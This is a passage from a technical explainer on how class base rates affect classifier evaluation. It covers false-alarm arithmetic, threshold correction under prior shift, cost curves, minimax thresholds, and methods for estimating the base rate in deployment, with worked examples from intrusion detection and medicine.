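*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) brought this argument to computer security. Its example is a small computer network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two attempted break-ins a day, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. The base rate is then 2 in 100,000. A detector that flags every intrusion record and one negative in 100,000 has a precision of 66%, or 58% if its sensitivity is a more realistic 70%. If it flags one negative in 1,000, its precision is about 2% even with perfect sensitivity.

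On this network, even a false-positive rate of one in 1,000 means about 100 false alarms a day if the software examines the records in groups of ten, compared with at most two real ones. Axelsson expected the person in charge to start ignoring the alarms, and cited research on power stations and paper mills, where operators seem to stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. The paper therefore proposes judging false alarms against the number of intrusions a detector can be expected to find, rather than the number of negatives. Several of the published detectors it reviewed had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, though a few came close to the target.

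Erbacher repeated the exercise for a large network, using traffic figures from 2011. If 0.37% of data packets set off a false alarm, the network would produce about 442,000 false alarms an hour. If each analyst could check 12 alarms an hour, checking them all would take about 37,000 analysts on every shift.

By the rule of three, showing a false-positive rate below one in 100,000 takes 300,000 clean events, which Axelsson's small network generates in three days. It is harder to know that these events contain no undetected intrusions and that three days of traffic represent the rest of the year. Axelsson raises the second problem about the largest evaluation of its time, which used simulated traffic. Detection rates fell sharply when the evaluators introduced unfamiliar attacks, but false alarms didn't increase. Axelsson suspected that this was because the evaluators had varied the attacks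 but not the harmless traffic, though the data were not available to check.

### Easy and hard negatives

A large number of negatives is no help if they are the wrong ones. Suppose that a classifier looks for threats in online posts, and that 1% of harmless posts resemble threats, perhaps because they quote one in order to report it. The classifier flags 2% of these lookalikes and 0.001% of other harmless posts. With a sensitivity of 90% and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the choice of negatives alone produces three very different forecasts:

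| Negatives in the test set | Measured false-positive rate | Predicted precision |
|---|---|---|
| No lookalikes | 0.00001 | 90% |
| 1% lookalikes, as in use | 0.00021 | 30% |
| Half lookalikes | 0.01 | 0.9% |

Convenient negatives, such as healthy volunteers or randomly chosen posts from a quiet forum, tend to produce the first error. Building a test set from an earlier system's mistakes risks the last error. Metz says the negatives should include normal variants as often as they occur in practice. The positives should likewise include early and advanced disease in realistic proportions, since early disease may be harder to see.

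Testers sometimes choose a test's difficulty deliberately. *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) suggests a "Three Bears" rule for comparing algorithms: the database should be neither too difficult nor too easy. This makes sense for ranking products, because a test that every product passes can't separate them. But the resulting false-positive rate reflects the testers' choice of cases and is a poor guide to the rate at any particular airport or office. To measure that rate, the paper describes operational tests with the real users in the real setting, where it is harder to establish who each person truly was.

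When two methods are tested on different sets, a difference in difficulty can even reverse their ranking. *The evaluation crisis in artificial intelligence‐driven computational biology* (Khang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) gives a made-up example in which method B beats method A on both easy cases (99% correct against 95%) and hard ones (60% against 50%). But A scores 90.5% on a test set that is nine-tenths easy cases, while B scores 63.9% on one that is nine-tenths hard cases.

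Developers can still collect hard negatives on purpose if they label them as such and later weight each group by its share of negatives in deployment. In the threat example, 5,000 lookalikes would produce about 100 false alarms, as many as half a million randomly chosen negatives would. Weighting the two groups gives an overall false-positive rate of 1% × 2% + 99% × 0.001%, or 0.00021. This method requires an estimate of how common lookalikes are, and it still needs a large sample of ordinary negatives. The rule of three applies to each group separately, so 5,000 ordinary posts with no false alarms would still be consistent with a false-positive rate as high as 0.0006 among such posts.

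### Which metrics change with the base rate

Some of the usual summary figures change with the base rate, and others don't. Sensitivity and specificity generally stay the same, though sensitivity sometimes varies with the base rate. The *area under the ROC curve*, or AUC, also generally stays the same. The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, and the AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative.

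Metrics that mix the two classes change with the base rate. They include accuracy, precision, F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity) and the *Matthews coefficient* (the correlation between being flagged and being positive). The table shows the running example with its threshold fixed at 1.8.

| Metric | Base rate 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 58% | 58% | 58% | 58% |
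| Specificity | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Accuracy | 77% | 93% | 96% | 96% |
| Precision | 94% | 64% | 14% | 1.6% |
| F1 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

As a condition becomes rarer, accuracy rises while precision falls sharply. The Matthews coefficient changes little down to a base rate of 10% and then falls steeply, so a good value from a mildly unbalanced test set is weak evidence of a good value for a rare condition.

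When a metric depends on the base rate, as accuracy does, a shift in the base rate can also change which of two tests looks better. Metz compares a test with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity to one with 40% sensitivity and 96% specificity. At a base rate of one in six, both are 87% accurate. At a base rate of 60%, the first is 78% accurate and the second 62%. At 1%, the first is 90% accurate and the second 95%.

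The AUC is a reasonable measure of how well a classifier separates the classes in general, but developers can't use it to choose a threshold, because it summarises all thresholds at once and doesn't account for the base rate or the consequences of each kind of error. It also barely reflects performance at the low false-positive rates that matter for rare conditions. Rates below 0.001 account for at most a thousandth of the area under the curve, so a classifier could be perfect or useless there with almost no effect on the AUC. The classifier in the running example has an AUC of 0.92 but catches only 4% of positives at a false-positive rate of 0.00009. Khang and colleagues therefore want developers to report performance at the thresholds people will use.

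### An apparent gain from a fixed cut-off

A comparison between classifiers can be misleading even when both are tested on the same data. In *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026) studied whether language models' estimates of feature importance could help a regression model predict outcomes in a new population. In one dataset, they trained models on women aged 29 or under and tested them on older women, which raised the base rate of diabetes from 21% to 49.5%. In another, they trained on heart patients from Cleveland and tested on patients from Hungary and Switzerland, which raised the base rate from 46% to 53%.

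Langseth and colleagues found that the new method's gains in F1 were statistically significant at the conventional cut-off of 0.5 on the predicted probability, but not when every model, including the ordinary one, used the threshold that gave the best F1 on the training population. At 0.5, all eight comparisons across the two datasets were significant, and the new method raised F1 on the diabetes data by 0.089 (confidence interval 0.039 to 0.143). At the tuned thresholds, 0.25 for diabetes and 0.33 for heart disease, none of the eight gains remained significant. On the diabetes data, changing the threshold alone raised the ordinary model's F1 by 0.166, nearly twice the new method's gain at 0.5.

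The new method tended to give higher probabilities, which put more cases above 0.5 in a population where more cases were positive. Its AUC was almost the same as the ordinary model's. Its probabilities were better on average, although for diabetes the confidence intervals for the improvement include zero.

Langseth and colleagues recommend tuning every model's threshold on the training population, documenting any change in the base rate, and reporting scores that evaluate the predicted probabilities. This makes the comparison fair but does not adapt the threshold to the new population, because the value of 0.25 came from data with the old base rate. Probability scores also depend on the mix of positives and negatives, because they average over all cases.

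### Recalculating results for other base rates

Once a test has measured sensitivity and specificity at a threshold, anyone can calculate the other metrics for a population with a different base rate. McFadden, Inglis and Reynolds (2026), in *An open-source, configurable machine learning pipeline for predicting blood culture outcomes*, include this calculation in their software. The software uses routine blood counts to predict whether a blood culture, the standard test for a bloodstream infection, will be positive. Typically 5% to 15% of cultures are positive, depending on the setting. The software recalculates the other metrics across that range while holding sensitivity and specificity at their measured values.

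Precision changes greatly even over this modest range. With a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 40%, it would be about 10% at a base rate of 5% and 26% at 15%. A hospital can use the curve to find the precision at its own base rate before deciding whether the tool is worth having. Khang and colleagues ask for the same practice in biology generally, with the original and adjusted figures side by side and the assumptions stated.

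The calculation assumes prior shift, and McFadden and colleagues say that it does not replace testing in other populations. The measured values may also be too favourable, because the software treats every row of data as independent and can put repeated cultures from one patient in both the training and the test data unless the user removes the repeats first.

The software recalculates results for two thresholds, a default of 0.3 and the one with the largest gap between sensitivity and the false-positive rate. Neither changes with the base rate, although a threshold based on the relative harm of false positives and false negatives would.

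## Moving the threshold to a new base rate

A hospital that knows its own base rate can recalculate the metrics, as McFadden and colleagues do, to see how a fixed threshold will perform at that rate. It can also calculate where the threshold should be. This takes no retraining or new labels, provided that only the base rate has changed. The arithmetic is the same whether the new base rate comes from a survey, past records or an estimate based on unlabelled cases.

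### Correcting the odds

Take a classifier whose probabilities are calibrated for a test set with a base rate of 50%, so that nine in ten of the cases it scored 0.9 there were positive. Someone now wants to use it where the base rate is 1%. To correct a score of 0.9:

1. Turn the probability into odds. 0.9 becomes 9 to 1.
2. Divide the new population's odds by the old population's odds. Here that is 1/99 divided by 1, or 1/99.
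3. Multiply the two. 9 × 1/99 is 1/11.
4. Turn the result back into a probability. Odds of 1 to 11 are a probability of 1/12, or 0.083.
5. Flag the case if the result exceeds the action probability.

With a cost ratio of 20, the action probability is 0.048, so the user should still flag this case, even though it is now eleven times as likely to be negative as positive. A case that scored 0.7 in the old population now has a probability of 0.023, so the user should no longer flag it.

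The correction works because dividing a case's odds by the old population's odds leaves the likelihood ratio of its score, which prior shift does not change. Multiplying by the new population's odds then gives the new answer. Elkan states the same result in probabilities, as Theorem 2. If p is the probability that is correct at the old base rate b, the probability at the new base rate b′ is

p′ = b′ × (p − pb) / (b − pb + b′p − bb′)

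In Elkan's proof, p and b determine the ratio of how common the case's features are in one class to how common they are in the other. The correction requires only this ratio, so it works even though p and b leave too many unknowns to determine the two frequencies separately. The theorem concerns true probabilities, so it holds for any kind of classifier. If the classifier's probabilities are wrong to begin with, the formula carries the error over to the new population.

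The correction is simplest in log-odds, where multiplication becomes addition:

new log-odds = old log-odds + log-odds of b′ − log-odds of b

Moving the base rate from 50% to 1% subtracts 4.6 from the log-odds of every case. Because every case shifts by the same amount, their order and the AUC stay the same. The correction makes better use of the classifier's ability to separate the classes but cannot improve that ability.

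### Moving the threshold and leaving the scores alone

The user can instead apply the correction backwards, to the threshold. In the running example, a corrected probability of 0.048 means odds of 1 to 20. Multiplying by 99 undoes the correction and gives odds of 4.95 to 1, or a probability of 0.83. A user who keeps the old probabilities should therefore raise the threshold from 0.048 to 0.83. This is equivalent to raising the threshold on the raw scores from −0.5 to 1.8.

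Both routes flag the same cases. Moving the threshold is easier when software outside the user's control produces the scores. Correcting the scores is safer when people read them, because a doctor who sees "0.83" beside a patient's name will probably not guess that the corrected probability is 4.8%. Correcting them is also better when costs differ from case to case, as in Elkan's fraud example, because each case then needs its own threshold.

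A third route is to retrain on a rebalanced training set, so that the usual cut-off of 0.5 becomes the right one. Elkan's Theorem 1 gives the number of negatives needed. For the running example at 1%, developers who start from a balanced training set would multiply the negatives by 4.95, by weighting, duplicating or collecting them, while keeping the mix of negative cases the same. Elkan advises against relying on this, and recommends learning from the training set as it is and making the decision explicitly from the probabilities. Changing the balance has little effect on what standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods learn, apart from the base rate, and it can do harm. When a class is very rare, C4.5, a widely used tree-learning program, often prunes the whole tree to a single node that labels every case negative. If nobody knows the eventual base rate at training time, a balanced training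 set is a reasonable choice, because the probabilities can be converted later.

### Scores that are not calibrated

Neural networks are often overconfident, and the usual remedy is *temperature scaling*, which divides every log-odds by one number chosen on labelled data. This moves probabilities towards 0.5 or away from it. It cannot correct for a change in the base rate, because a score of 0.5 has log-odds of zero and stays at 0.5 whatever the divisor. In the example above, 0.5 has to become 0.01 and 0.9 has to become 0.083, but no positive divisor can move a score across 0.5.

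Adding a constant, usually called a bias or intercept term, to the log-odds corrects exactly for a change in base rate. *Platt scaling* fits both a multiplier and a constant, so it can correct overconfidence and the base rate together if labelled cases from the new population are available. Temperature scaling alone transferred poorly when Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, changed the class shares in five labelled text datasets. The shift raised calibration error more with temperature scaling than with the raw probabilities in 31 of 35 combinations of model and dataset.

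Without new labels, developers should first set the multiplier and the constant using labelled data from the old population, and then add the base-rate term. In the running example, skipping the first step raises the cost moderately at a base rate of 1%. If the classifier's log-odds are twice as large as they should be, the corrected threshold is a score of 1.4 instead of 1.8, and the cost rises by 13%. If they are half as large as they should be, the threshold is 2.6 and the cost rises by 25%.

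Some scores rank cases well but are unreliable as probabilities. Elkan gives the example of naive Bayes classifiers, which usually rank cases correctly but produce probabilities too close to 0 or 1. Developers can instead search labelled data for the threshold that minimizes the total harm from errors, after reweighting the old data to match the new base rate. If the base rate falls from 50% to 1%, each positive counts as 0.02 of a case and each negative as 1.98 cases.

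Both methods are limited by the information in the test set. Of 500 negatives in the running example, about 18 score above 1.8, which is just enough to set the threshold roughly. At a base rate of 0.1%, the threshold is 2.96, and the expected number of negatives above it is less than one. Correcting the threshold for a very low base rate therefore depends on the shape of the score distribution in a region where the developers have seen almost no negatives.

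### The base rate built into the scores

The formula also needs the right *old* base rate, which is easy to get wrong. *Cost Curves* (Drummond and Holte, 2005) identifies at least three base rates for a classifier: the share of positives in its training data, in its test data, and in deployment. The b in Elkan's theorem is the base rate for which the classifier's probabilities are correct. This is often the training set's base rate, but not if the developers gave the rare cases extra weight or duplicated them during training, because that has the same effect as raising the base rate.

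The discrepancy can be large, as it is for EchoNext-Mini, a model that uses electrocardiograms to estimate the probability of each of eleven heart conditions and of having any of them. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (Otabor, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) reports the model's results on 45,878 patients at another hospital. The conditions' frequencies ranged from 0.6% to 22.4% of patients, but the model's average probability for each was between 28% and 42%. The model overstated the probabilities nearly as much on its own benchmark test set, so the change of hospital was not the main cause. The constant terms in its final layer were all within 0.05 of zero, as expected for scores built for a base rate of 50%, even though the conditions' frequencies in the training data differed more than sixtyfold.

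Otabor and colleagues applied the log-odds correction with b set to 50%, adding the log-odds of each condition's training frequency, which is listed in the released files. On the benchmark, the average gap between the mean prediction and the true frequency fell from 25.1 percentage points to 1.4. At the new hospital, 5.1% of patients had aortic stenosis, and the correction brought the mean prediction from 40% to within half a percentage point of that rate. The output for having any condition was nearly right before the correction because 47% of patients had at least one, which is close to 50%.

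Because this correction moves the probabilities to the training data's base rates, it still leaves an error wherever the local rate differs. For fluid around the heart, which was about half as common at the new hospital as on the benchmark, the corrected predictions were still less accurate than giving every patient the average risk. Platt scaling on local labels did slightly better than the average risk. A hospital that knew its own base rate could have corrected to that rate instead, but it would also have needed to know that the original scores reflected a 50% base rate. Suppose a condition affects 5% of the training data and 1% of the hospital's patients. Anyone who entered 5% as the old base rate, instead of 50%, would get odds 19 times too high.

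A model that was not trained on the task has no training base rate. Iqbal and colleagues studied *typed decision models*, which take a text and a list of options from the user and return a probability for each option. As a substitute for the training base rate, they averaged a model's predictions over a set of unlabelled examples and called the result its implicit prior. On a hate-speech dataset, three such models gave hate speech an average probability of 44% to 58%, although it made up 31% of the examples. On financial news sentences, a commercial model called Jev gave "neutral" an average probability of 41%, although about 60% of the sentences were neutral. On requests to digital assistants, the averages were close to the true shares.

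Iqbal and colleagues then changed the class shares, estimated the new shares from unlabelled cases and corrected the probabilities. With the implicit prior as the old base rate, the correction lowered Jev's calibration error by 2.7 points on the financial sentences and 1.8 on hate speech. With the true class shares as the old base rate, it left every model without task training worse calibrated on those two datasets than no correction did. Recalibrating on labelled examples before the correction helped much more. On hate speech, it reduced Jev's calibration error from 0.271 to 0.071, compared with 0.254 for correcting with the implicit prior alone. The base-rate changes in these tests were mostly moderate, and they raised Jev's error rate on the financial sentences it accepted at a fixed confidence threshold only from 20.5% to 20.9%. When the shift is mild, poor calibration can easily be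 the bigger problem.

The average prediction is also only a rough guide to the base rate built into the scores. In the running example, probabilities that are correct at a 50% base rate average about 23% in a population where 1% of cases are positive, because most cases are negatives with low scores. Treating 23% as the old base rate would leave the corrected odds more than three times too high. If labelled cases are available, it is better to fit the constant directly.

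### What the correction is worth

The natural measure of a corrected threshold is its *expected cost* per case:

expected cost = base rate × miss rate × miss cost + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate × false-alarm cost

Developers can recalculate it for a new base rate, as they can precision, without labels from the new population.

Godau and colleagues measured the benefit of correcting for base-rate shift on 30 medical image classification tasks, in a 2023 conference paper and again in *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025). The 2023 study varied the deployment class ratio from 1:1 to 10:1. Thresholds tuned on the development data did not transfer, and correcting for the new base rates lowered expected cost by about 25%. The 2025 paper reports that ignoring the shift leads to poorly calibrated probabilities and inaccurate performance estimates, as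 well as a poor threshold. It also proposes a workflow that estimates the new base rates from unlabeled images, so hospitals don't need to label any.

The 25% saving is much smaller than the 83% saving in the running example at a base rate of 1%, mainly because the imbalance is 10 to 1 rather than 99 to 1. Many screening problems are even more imbalanced, so an uncorrected threshold does more damage, but a corrected one depends on fewer negatives.

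### A base rate known only roughly

The new base rate is usually uncertain. The table shows what happens in the running example when the true base rate is 1% but the user sets the threshold for a different rate. Costs are per 10,000 cases, and flagging nobody would cost 2,000.

| Assumed base rate | Threshold | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.96 | 1,680 |
| 0.5% | 2.15 | 1,280 |
| 1% (correct) | 1.80 | 1,200 |
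| 2% | 1.45 | 1,310 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 2,870 |

Misestimating the base rate by a factor of two adds 10% or less to the loss, so a rough estimate is well worth having. Misestimating it by a factor of ten adds 40% in one direction and 140% in the other. If the assumed base rate is above about 5%, using the classifier here leads to a greater loss than flagging nobody.

Small errors in the estimated base rate add little to the total cost. For a fixed threshold, total cost plotted against the base rate is a straight line. The cost of using the best threshold at each base rate is a curve that bends downwards, and *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* (2012) notes that each straight line is tangent to this curve at the base rate for which its threshold is best. The line and the curve are therefore almost the same near that point, but the gap between them grows faster and faster further away.

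### Cost curves

Drummond and Holte turn this geometry into a chart for comparing classifiers. When a false positive and a miss are equally bad, the horizontal axis is the base rate and the vertical axis is the error rate. Each threshold is a straight line that starts at its false-positive rate on the left, where every case is negative, and ends at its miss rate on the right, where every case is positive. Flagging nobody gives the diagonal rising from zero to one, and flagging everybody gives the diagonal falling from one to zero. At each base rate, the best threshold has the lowest line, and these lowest segments form the classifier's cost curve.

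For unequal costs, the horizontal axis becomes

(base rate × miss cost) / (base rate × miss cost + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm cost)

and the vertical axis becomes expected cost as a share of what it would cost to get every case wrong. The lines themselves stay where they are. In the running example, a base rate of 1% sits at 0.17 on the new axis and a base rate of 50% at 0.95.

The chart makes some comparisons easy that are awkward on a ROC curve. On a set of Japanese credit applications, Drummond and Holte compare a full decision tree with a rule that asks a single question. The tree makes fewer errors when less than 44.5% of the cases are positive, and the single question makes fewer above that. A reader can also see where a line lies below both diagonals, which marks the range in which the threshold is worth using at all. The limits are the same as the ones Pauker and Kassirer derived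 for a medical test. For four thresholds in the running example, they are:

| Threshold | Tuned for a base rate of | Worth using at base rates of |
|---|---|---|
| 2.96 | 0.1% | 0.05% to 5.7% |
| 1.80 | 1% | 0.3% to 10% |
| 0.60 | 10% | 1.5% to 31% |
| −0.50 | 50% | 3.4% to 71% |

Researchers have overlooked these limits in published work. Drummond and Holte approximately repeated part of a well-known comparison of cost-sensitive learning methods, which included a dataset of sonar readings and used cost ratios of up to 10. In the repeated runs, the classifiers trained on resampled data did worse than one of the diagonals at ratios of 5 and 10, so nobody should have used the classifiers being compared at those settings.

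### One threshold for a range of base rates

If the base rate may change and nobody can adjust the threshold in response, one threshold has to serve for the whole range. The *minimax* threshold has the lowest worst-case cost. Over all possible base rates, it is the threshold at which the miss rate times the miss cost equals the false-positive rate times the false-alarm cost, which makes the total cost the same at every base rate. In the running example, this threshold is about 0.03 and the total cost is 4,880 per 10,000 cases.

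The threshold with that guarantee, 0.03, does poorly when the condition is rare. It is the best threshold for a base rate of 26%, where even a well-tuned classifier does worst. At a base rate of 1%, its expected loss is four times that of the correct threshold and more than twice that of flagging nobody. Someone screening for a rare condition usually knows that the base rate is far below 26%, and the method should use that knowledge. *Discrete Box-Constrained Minimax Classifier for Uncertain and Imbalanced Class Proportions* limits the worst case to a stated range of base rates.

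Suppose the user is confident that the base rate lies between 0.5% and 5%. Costs in the running example rise with the base rate throughout that range, so the minimax choice is the threshold for 5%, regardless of how much is lost at the lower end. Alaiz-Rodríguez, Guerrero-Curieses and Cid-Sueiro (2007), in *Minimax Regret Classifier for Imprecise Class Distributions*, propose minimising the largest *regret* instead, where regret is the gap between the cost of the chosen classifier and that of the best one for the true base rate. This puts the threshold at 1.38, where the regret is the same at both ends of the range.

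A user willing to assign a probability to each possible base rate can choose the threshold that minimises the average cost. The cost of a fixed threshold changes linearly with the base rate, so the best single threshold is the one for the average base rate. If the log-odds of the base rate are uniformly distributed over the range, the average base rate is about 2% and the best threshold is 1.46.

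| Choice | Threshold | Cost at 0.5% | Cost at 1% | Cost at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct threshold for each base rate | varies | 720 | 1,200 | 3,090 |
| Lowest worst-case cost | 0.97 | 1,790 | 1,940 | 3,090 |
| Lowest worst-case regret | 1.38 | 1,100 | 1,360 | 3,480 |
| Lowest average cost | 1.46 | 1,020 | 1,310 | 3,620 |
| Flag nobody | none | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

Compared with the other two rules, minimising the worst-case cost saves at most 530 at the upper end of the range and costs about 700 or more extra at the lower end. It makes most sense for an organisation that could not survive the highest cost in the range. Otherwise the regret rule or the average is a better default, and their thresholds are so close that the choice between them hardly matters. At 0.5%, all three rules cost slightly or considerably more than flagging nobody, so narrowing the range would be worth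 some effort.

The uniform spread over log-odds comes from *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, where Flores and colleagues use it for the related problem of choosing a model before the base rate is known. They assume that users will correct the probabilities once they know the base rate. They take a lower and an upper bound on it from experts, surveys or earlier estimates, then score each model by its average net benefit over that range, with the probabilities corrected for each base rate. Averaging uniformly over log-odds stops the highest base rates from dominating. For a range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, about half the weight falls on each side of 1 in 1,000.

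The bounds also determine the range in which a model has to be calibrated. In the running example, base rates from 0.5% to 5% put the correct threshold on the old, balanced-set probabilities between 0.49 and 0.91. The ordinary log score, which measures how good a model's probabilities are, averages over every possible base rate, a range Flores and colleagues consider far too wide to be useful to a clinic.

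Averaging a model's performance over the same range of base rates for every group can also separate the model's quality from each group's base rate. Flores and colleagues compared predictions of death in intensive care for Black and white patients in public hospital records. The difference in accuracy between the groups came entirely from their different death rates. When the groups were compared at equal base rates, the model did worse for Black patients throughout the range. Flores and colleagues caution that the data contain too few deaths among Black patients to support a general conclusion.

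## Estimating the base rate in deployment

Every correction in the last section needs an estimate of the new base rate. The estimate can be rough. In the running example, setting the threshold for half or twice the true base rate raises the expected loss by at most about 10%. But cases in deployment arrive without labels, so someone has to label some of them or estimate the base rate from the classifier's output.

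### Labelling a random sample

The direct way to estimate the base rate is to sample live cases at random, determine the true status of each, and calculate the share that are positive. With n cases and a base rate of b, the standard error of this estimate is √(b(1 − b)/n).

When the condition is rare, the relative error of the estimated base rate depends almost entirely on the number of positives in the sample. Ten positives in 1,000 cases give an estimate of 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 1.8%. This estimate is precise enough to set a threshold, but reporting the base rate as a finding requires many more labels.

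| Base rate | Labels needed to expect ten positives | Labels needed for a 95% interval of ±20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 860 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 9,500 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 96,000 |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 960,000 |

The ±20% is relative, so at a base rate of 1% it means an interval from 0.8% to 1.2%.

The sample has to include unflagged cases, because labeling only flagged cases measures the classifier's precision but doesn't show how many positives fall below the threshold. Teams can label fewer cases by sampling high-scoring ones more heavily and reweighting the results, a method covered under content moderation.

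Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly label 1% of negatives as positive, a true base rate of 1% will look like 2%. The formula that corrects for a classifier's mistakes also corrects for reviewers' mistakes.

### Correcting the flag rate

The share of live cases that the classifier flags is easy to measure, but it is a poor estimate of the base rate. In the running example, with a threshold of 1.8 and a base rate of 1%, the classifier flags 4.1% of cases, because most flags are false alarms. The flag rate can also be too low. The strict test in the first section, with a sensitivity of 58% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, flags only 5.9% of cases when 10% are positive.

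Flags come from positives and negatives, so

flag rate = sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)

Solving for the base rate gives

base rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the running example, the estimated base rate is (4.14% − 3.59%) / (57.9% − 3.59%), or 1%. Under prior shift, the sensitivity and false-positive rate are the same as on the test set, so only the flag rate has to be measured in deployment. Epidemiologists call the formula the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, after Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978).

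The formula fails if the sensitivity equals the false-positive rate, because the classifier then flags the same share of cases whatever the base rate. It also gives a negative estimate when the flag rate is below the measured false-positive rate. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for epidemiologists, treats results below zero or above one as inconsistent with the assumed error rates. Either those rates are wrong for the population, or one of the measurements is off by chance.

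### Why the false-positive rate matters most

Chance alone will often do it when the condition is rare. Suppose the base rate in the running example is 1%, and that the developers measured the classifier's error rates on 1,000 negatives and 1,000 positives. They then count the flags among 10,000 live cases. Each measurement adds some error to the estimated base rate:

| Measurement | Standard error it adds, in percentage points |
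|---|---|
| Flag rate, from 10,000 live cases | 0.37 |
| False-positive rate, from 1,000 negatives | 1.07 |
| Sensitivity, from 1,000 positives | 0.03 |
| All three together | 1.13 |

The combined standard error is larger than the 1% base rate being estimated, so nearly one estimate in five will be below zero. Collecting more live cases hardly helps, because most of the error comes from the old test set. The test set would need about 8,600 negative cases to reduce the error due to the false-positive rate to 0.37 percentage points.

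Almost every live case is a negative, so an error of half a percentage point in the false-positive rate changes the expected number of flags by about 50 per 10,000 cases, while the positives contribute only 58 flags in total.

Labelling a random sample gives a much more precise estimate here. With 1,000 labelled live cases, the standard error is 0.31 points, and 77 would be enough to match the 1.13 points in the table. If the error rates were known perfectly, counting flags among 10,000 live cases would be about as precise as labelling 740 random cases. Estimating from flags makes more sense when the condition is fairly common, the classifier separates the classes well, or labels take months to arrive.

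The threshold used for counting can differ from the one used for decisions. At the old threshold of −0.5, where the classifier flags 69% of negatives, the same 1,000 negatives would add 4.8 points of error to the base-rate estimate. At 2.5 they would add 0.8 points, but only about six of them would score that high, so the measured false positive rate would be unreliable.

### Several classes at once

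The same estimate works for any number of classes. Epidemiologists published a forerunner in 1966, and statisticians have used the multiclass version since at least the 1990s. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) brought it to modern machine learning in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* and proved bounds on its error. They called it *black box shift estimation* because it needs only the classifier's decisions.

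The method starts from a *confusion matrix*, C, whose entries are the shares of test cases with each combination of predicted and true class. Let μ be the list of shares that the classifier assigns to each class in the live data, and let w be the list of ratios between each class's new share and its old one. Under prior shift,

μ = C × w, so w = C⁻¹ × μ

For the running example with a balanced test set, the matrix is:

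| | Truly negative | Truly positive |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 0.482 | 0.210 |
| Flagged | 0.018 | 0.290 |

In the live data, the classifier leaves 95.86% of cases unflagged and flags 4.14%. The ratios that satisfy both rows are 1.98 for negatives and 0.02 for positives. Multiplying each by the old share of 50% gives new shares of 99% and 1%, matching the Rogan–Gladen estimate. The last section used these same ratios as weights to make a balanced test set represent the new population.

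The method requires prior shift, and every class in the live data must also appear in the test data. The matrix must be invertible, which for two classes means that the sensitivity differs from the false-positive rate. With more classes, it means that no class's pattern of predictions is a linear combination of the others. The classifier can be biased or badly calibrated, because the matrix records its mistakes.

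Lipton and colleagues proved that the squared error roughly halves when the numbers of labelled and live cases both double. It grows when the classes are hard to tell apart or their shares have changed a lot. They recommend a balanced labelled set for developers who can choose its makeup but know nothing about the live shares. Developers who know the condition will be rare should use more of their labels on negatives, for the reason the running example shows.

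In tests on images of handwritten digits with simulated changes in class shares, the method's error fell faster as the amount of data grew than the error of an older method that compares the images themselves. The older method also became too slow beyond about 8,000 images. The new method did worse than the baseline on very small datasets, partly because it used half of the labelled images to train the classifier.

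If the classifier never predicts a rare class, the confusion matrix can't be inverted. Lipton and colleagues suggest replacing the classifier's decisions with its average predicted probabilities, which can still differ between classes, or merging the classes it can't separate.

Inverting the matrix can also produce negative shares. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (Sipka, Sulc and Matas, 2021) reports that this is common in practice. In its example, a classifier that is right 80% of the time on each of two classes happens to put every live case in the first class, and inverting the matrix gives shares of 133% and −33%. Lipton and colleagues set negative ratios to zero before retraining a classifier.

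Their alternative considers only possible shares, none of them negative, and picks those that make the observed decisions most probable. With two classes, this is the same as replacing a negative estimate with zero. With more classes, the other shares also adjust to fit the data. This beat the earlier methods in most of their image tests. But if the estimated base rate is zero, the threshold rule will flag nobody.

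### Expectation-maximisation

Counting flags treats a score just above the threshold the same as a very high one. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, use the probabilities themselves. Their method is a form of *expectation-maximisation* (EM), which alternates between estimating the unknown labels and estimating the base rate from them:

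1. Guess the base rate, usually starting with the old one.
2. Correct every live case's probability for that guess, using the odds correction from the last section.
3. Average the corrected probabilities. The result is the new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

Suppose a classifier calibrated at a base rate of 50% gives five live cases probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Each column starts with a guess at the deployment base rate and shows the five probabilities corrected for that guess. Their average becomes the guess for the next column.

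| Case | Guess 50% | Guess 36% | Guess 28.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.360 | 0.287 | 0.250 |

The first average is too high because it still reflects the old base rate. Correcting for 36% lowers every probability, which lowers the next average. With each repetition the average changes less, and it settles at about 20%, the base rate that makes the five scores most probable. Five cases are far too few for a real estimate, but the calculation is the same for larger samples.

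In the running example at a base rate of 1%, the first average would be 23%, which the last section warned against treating as a base rate. With exact probabilities and 10,000 live cases, the final EM estimate would have a standard error of about 0.25 percentage points, compared with 0.37 from counting flags at a threshold of 1.8.

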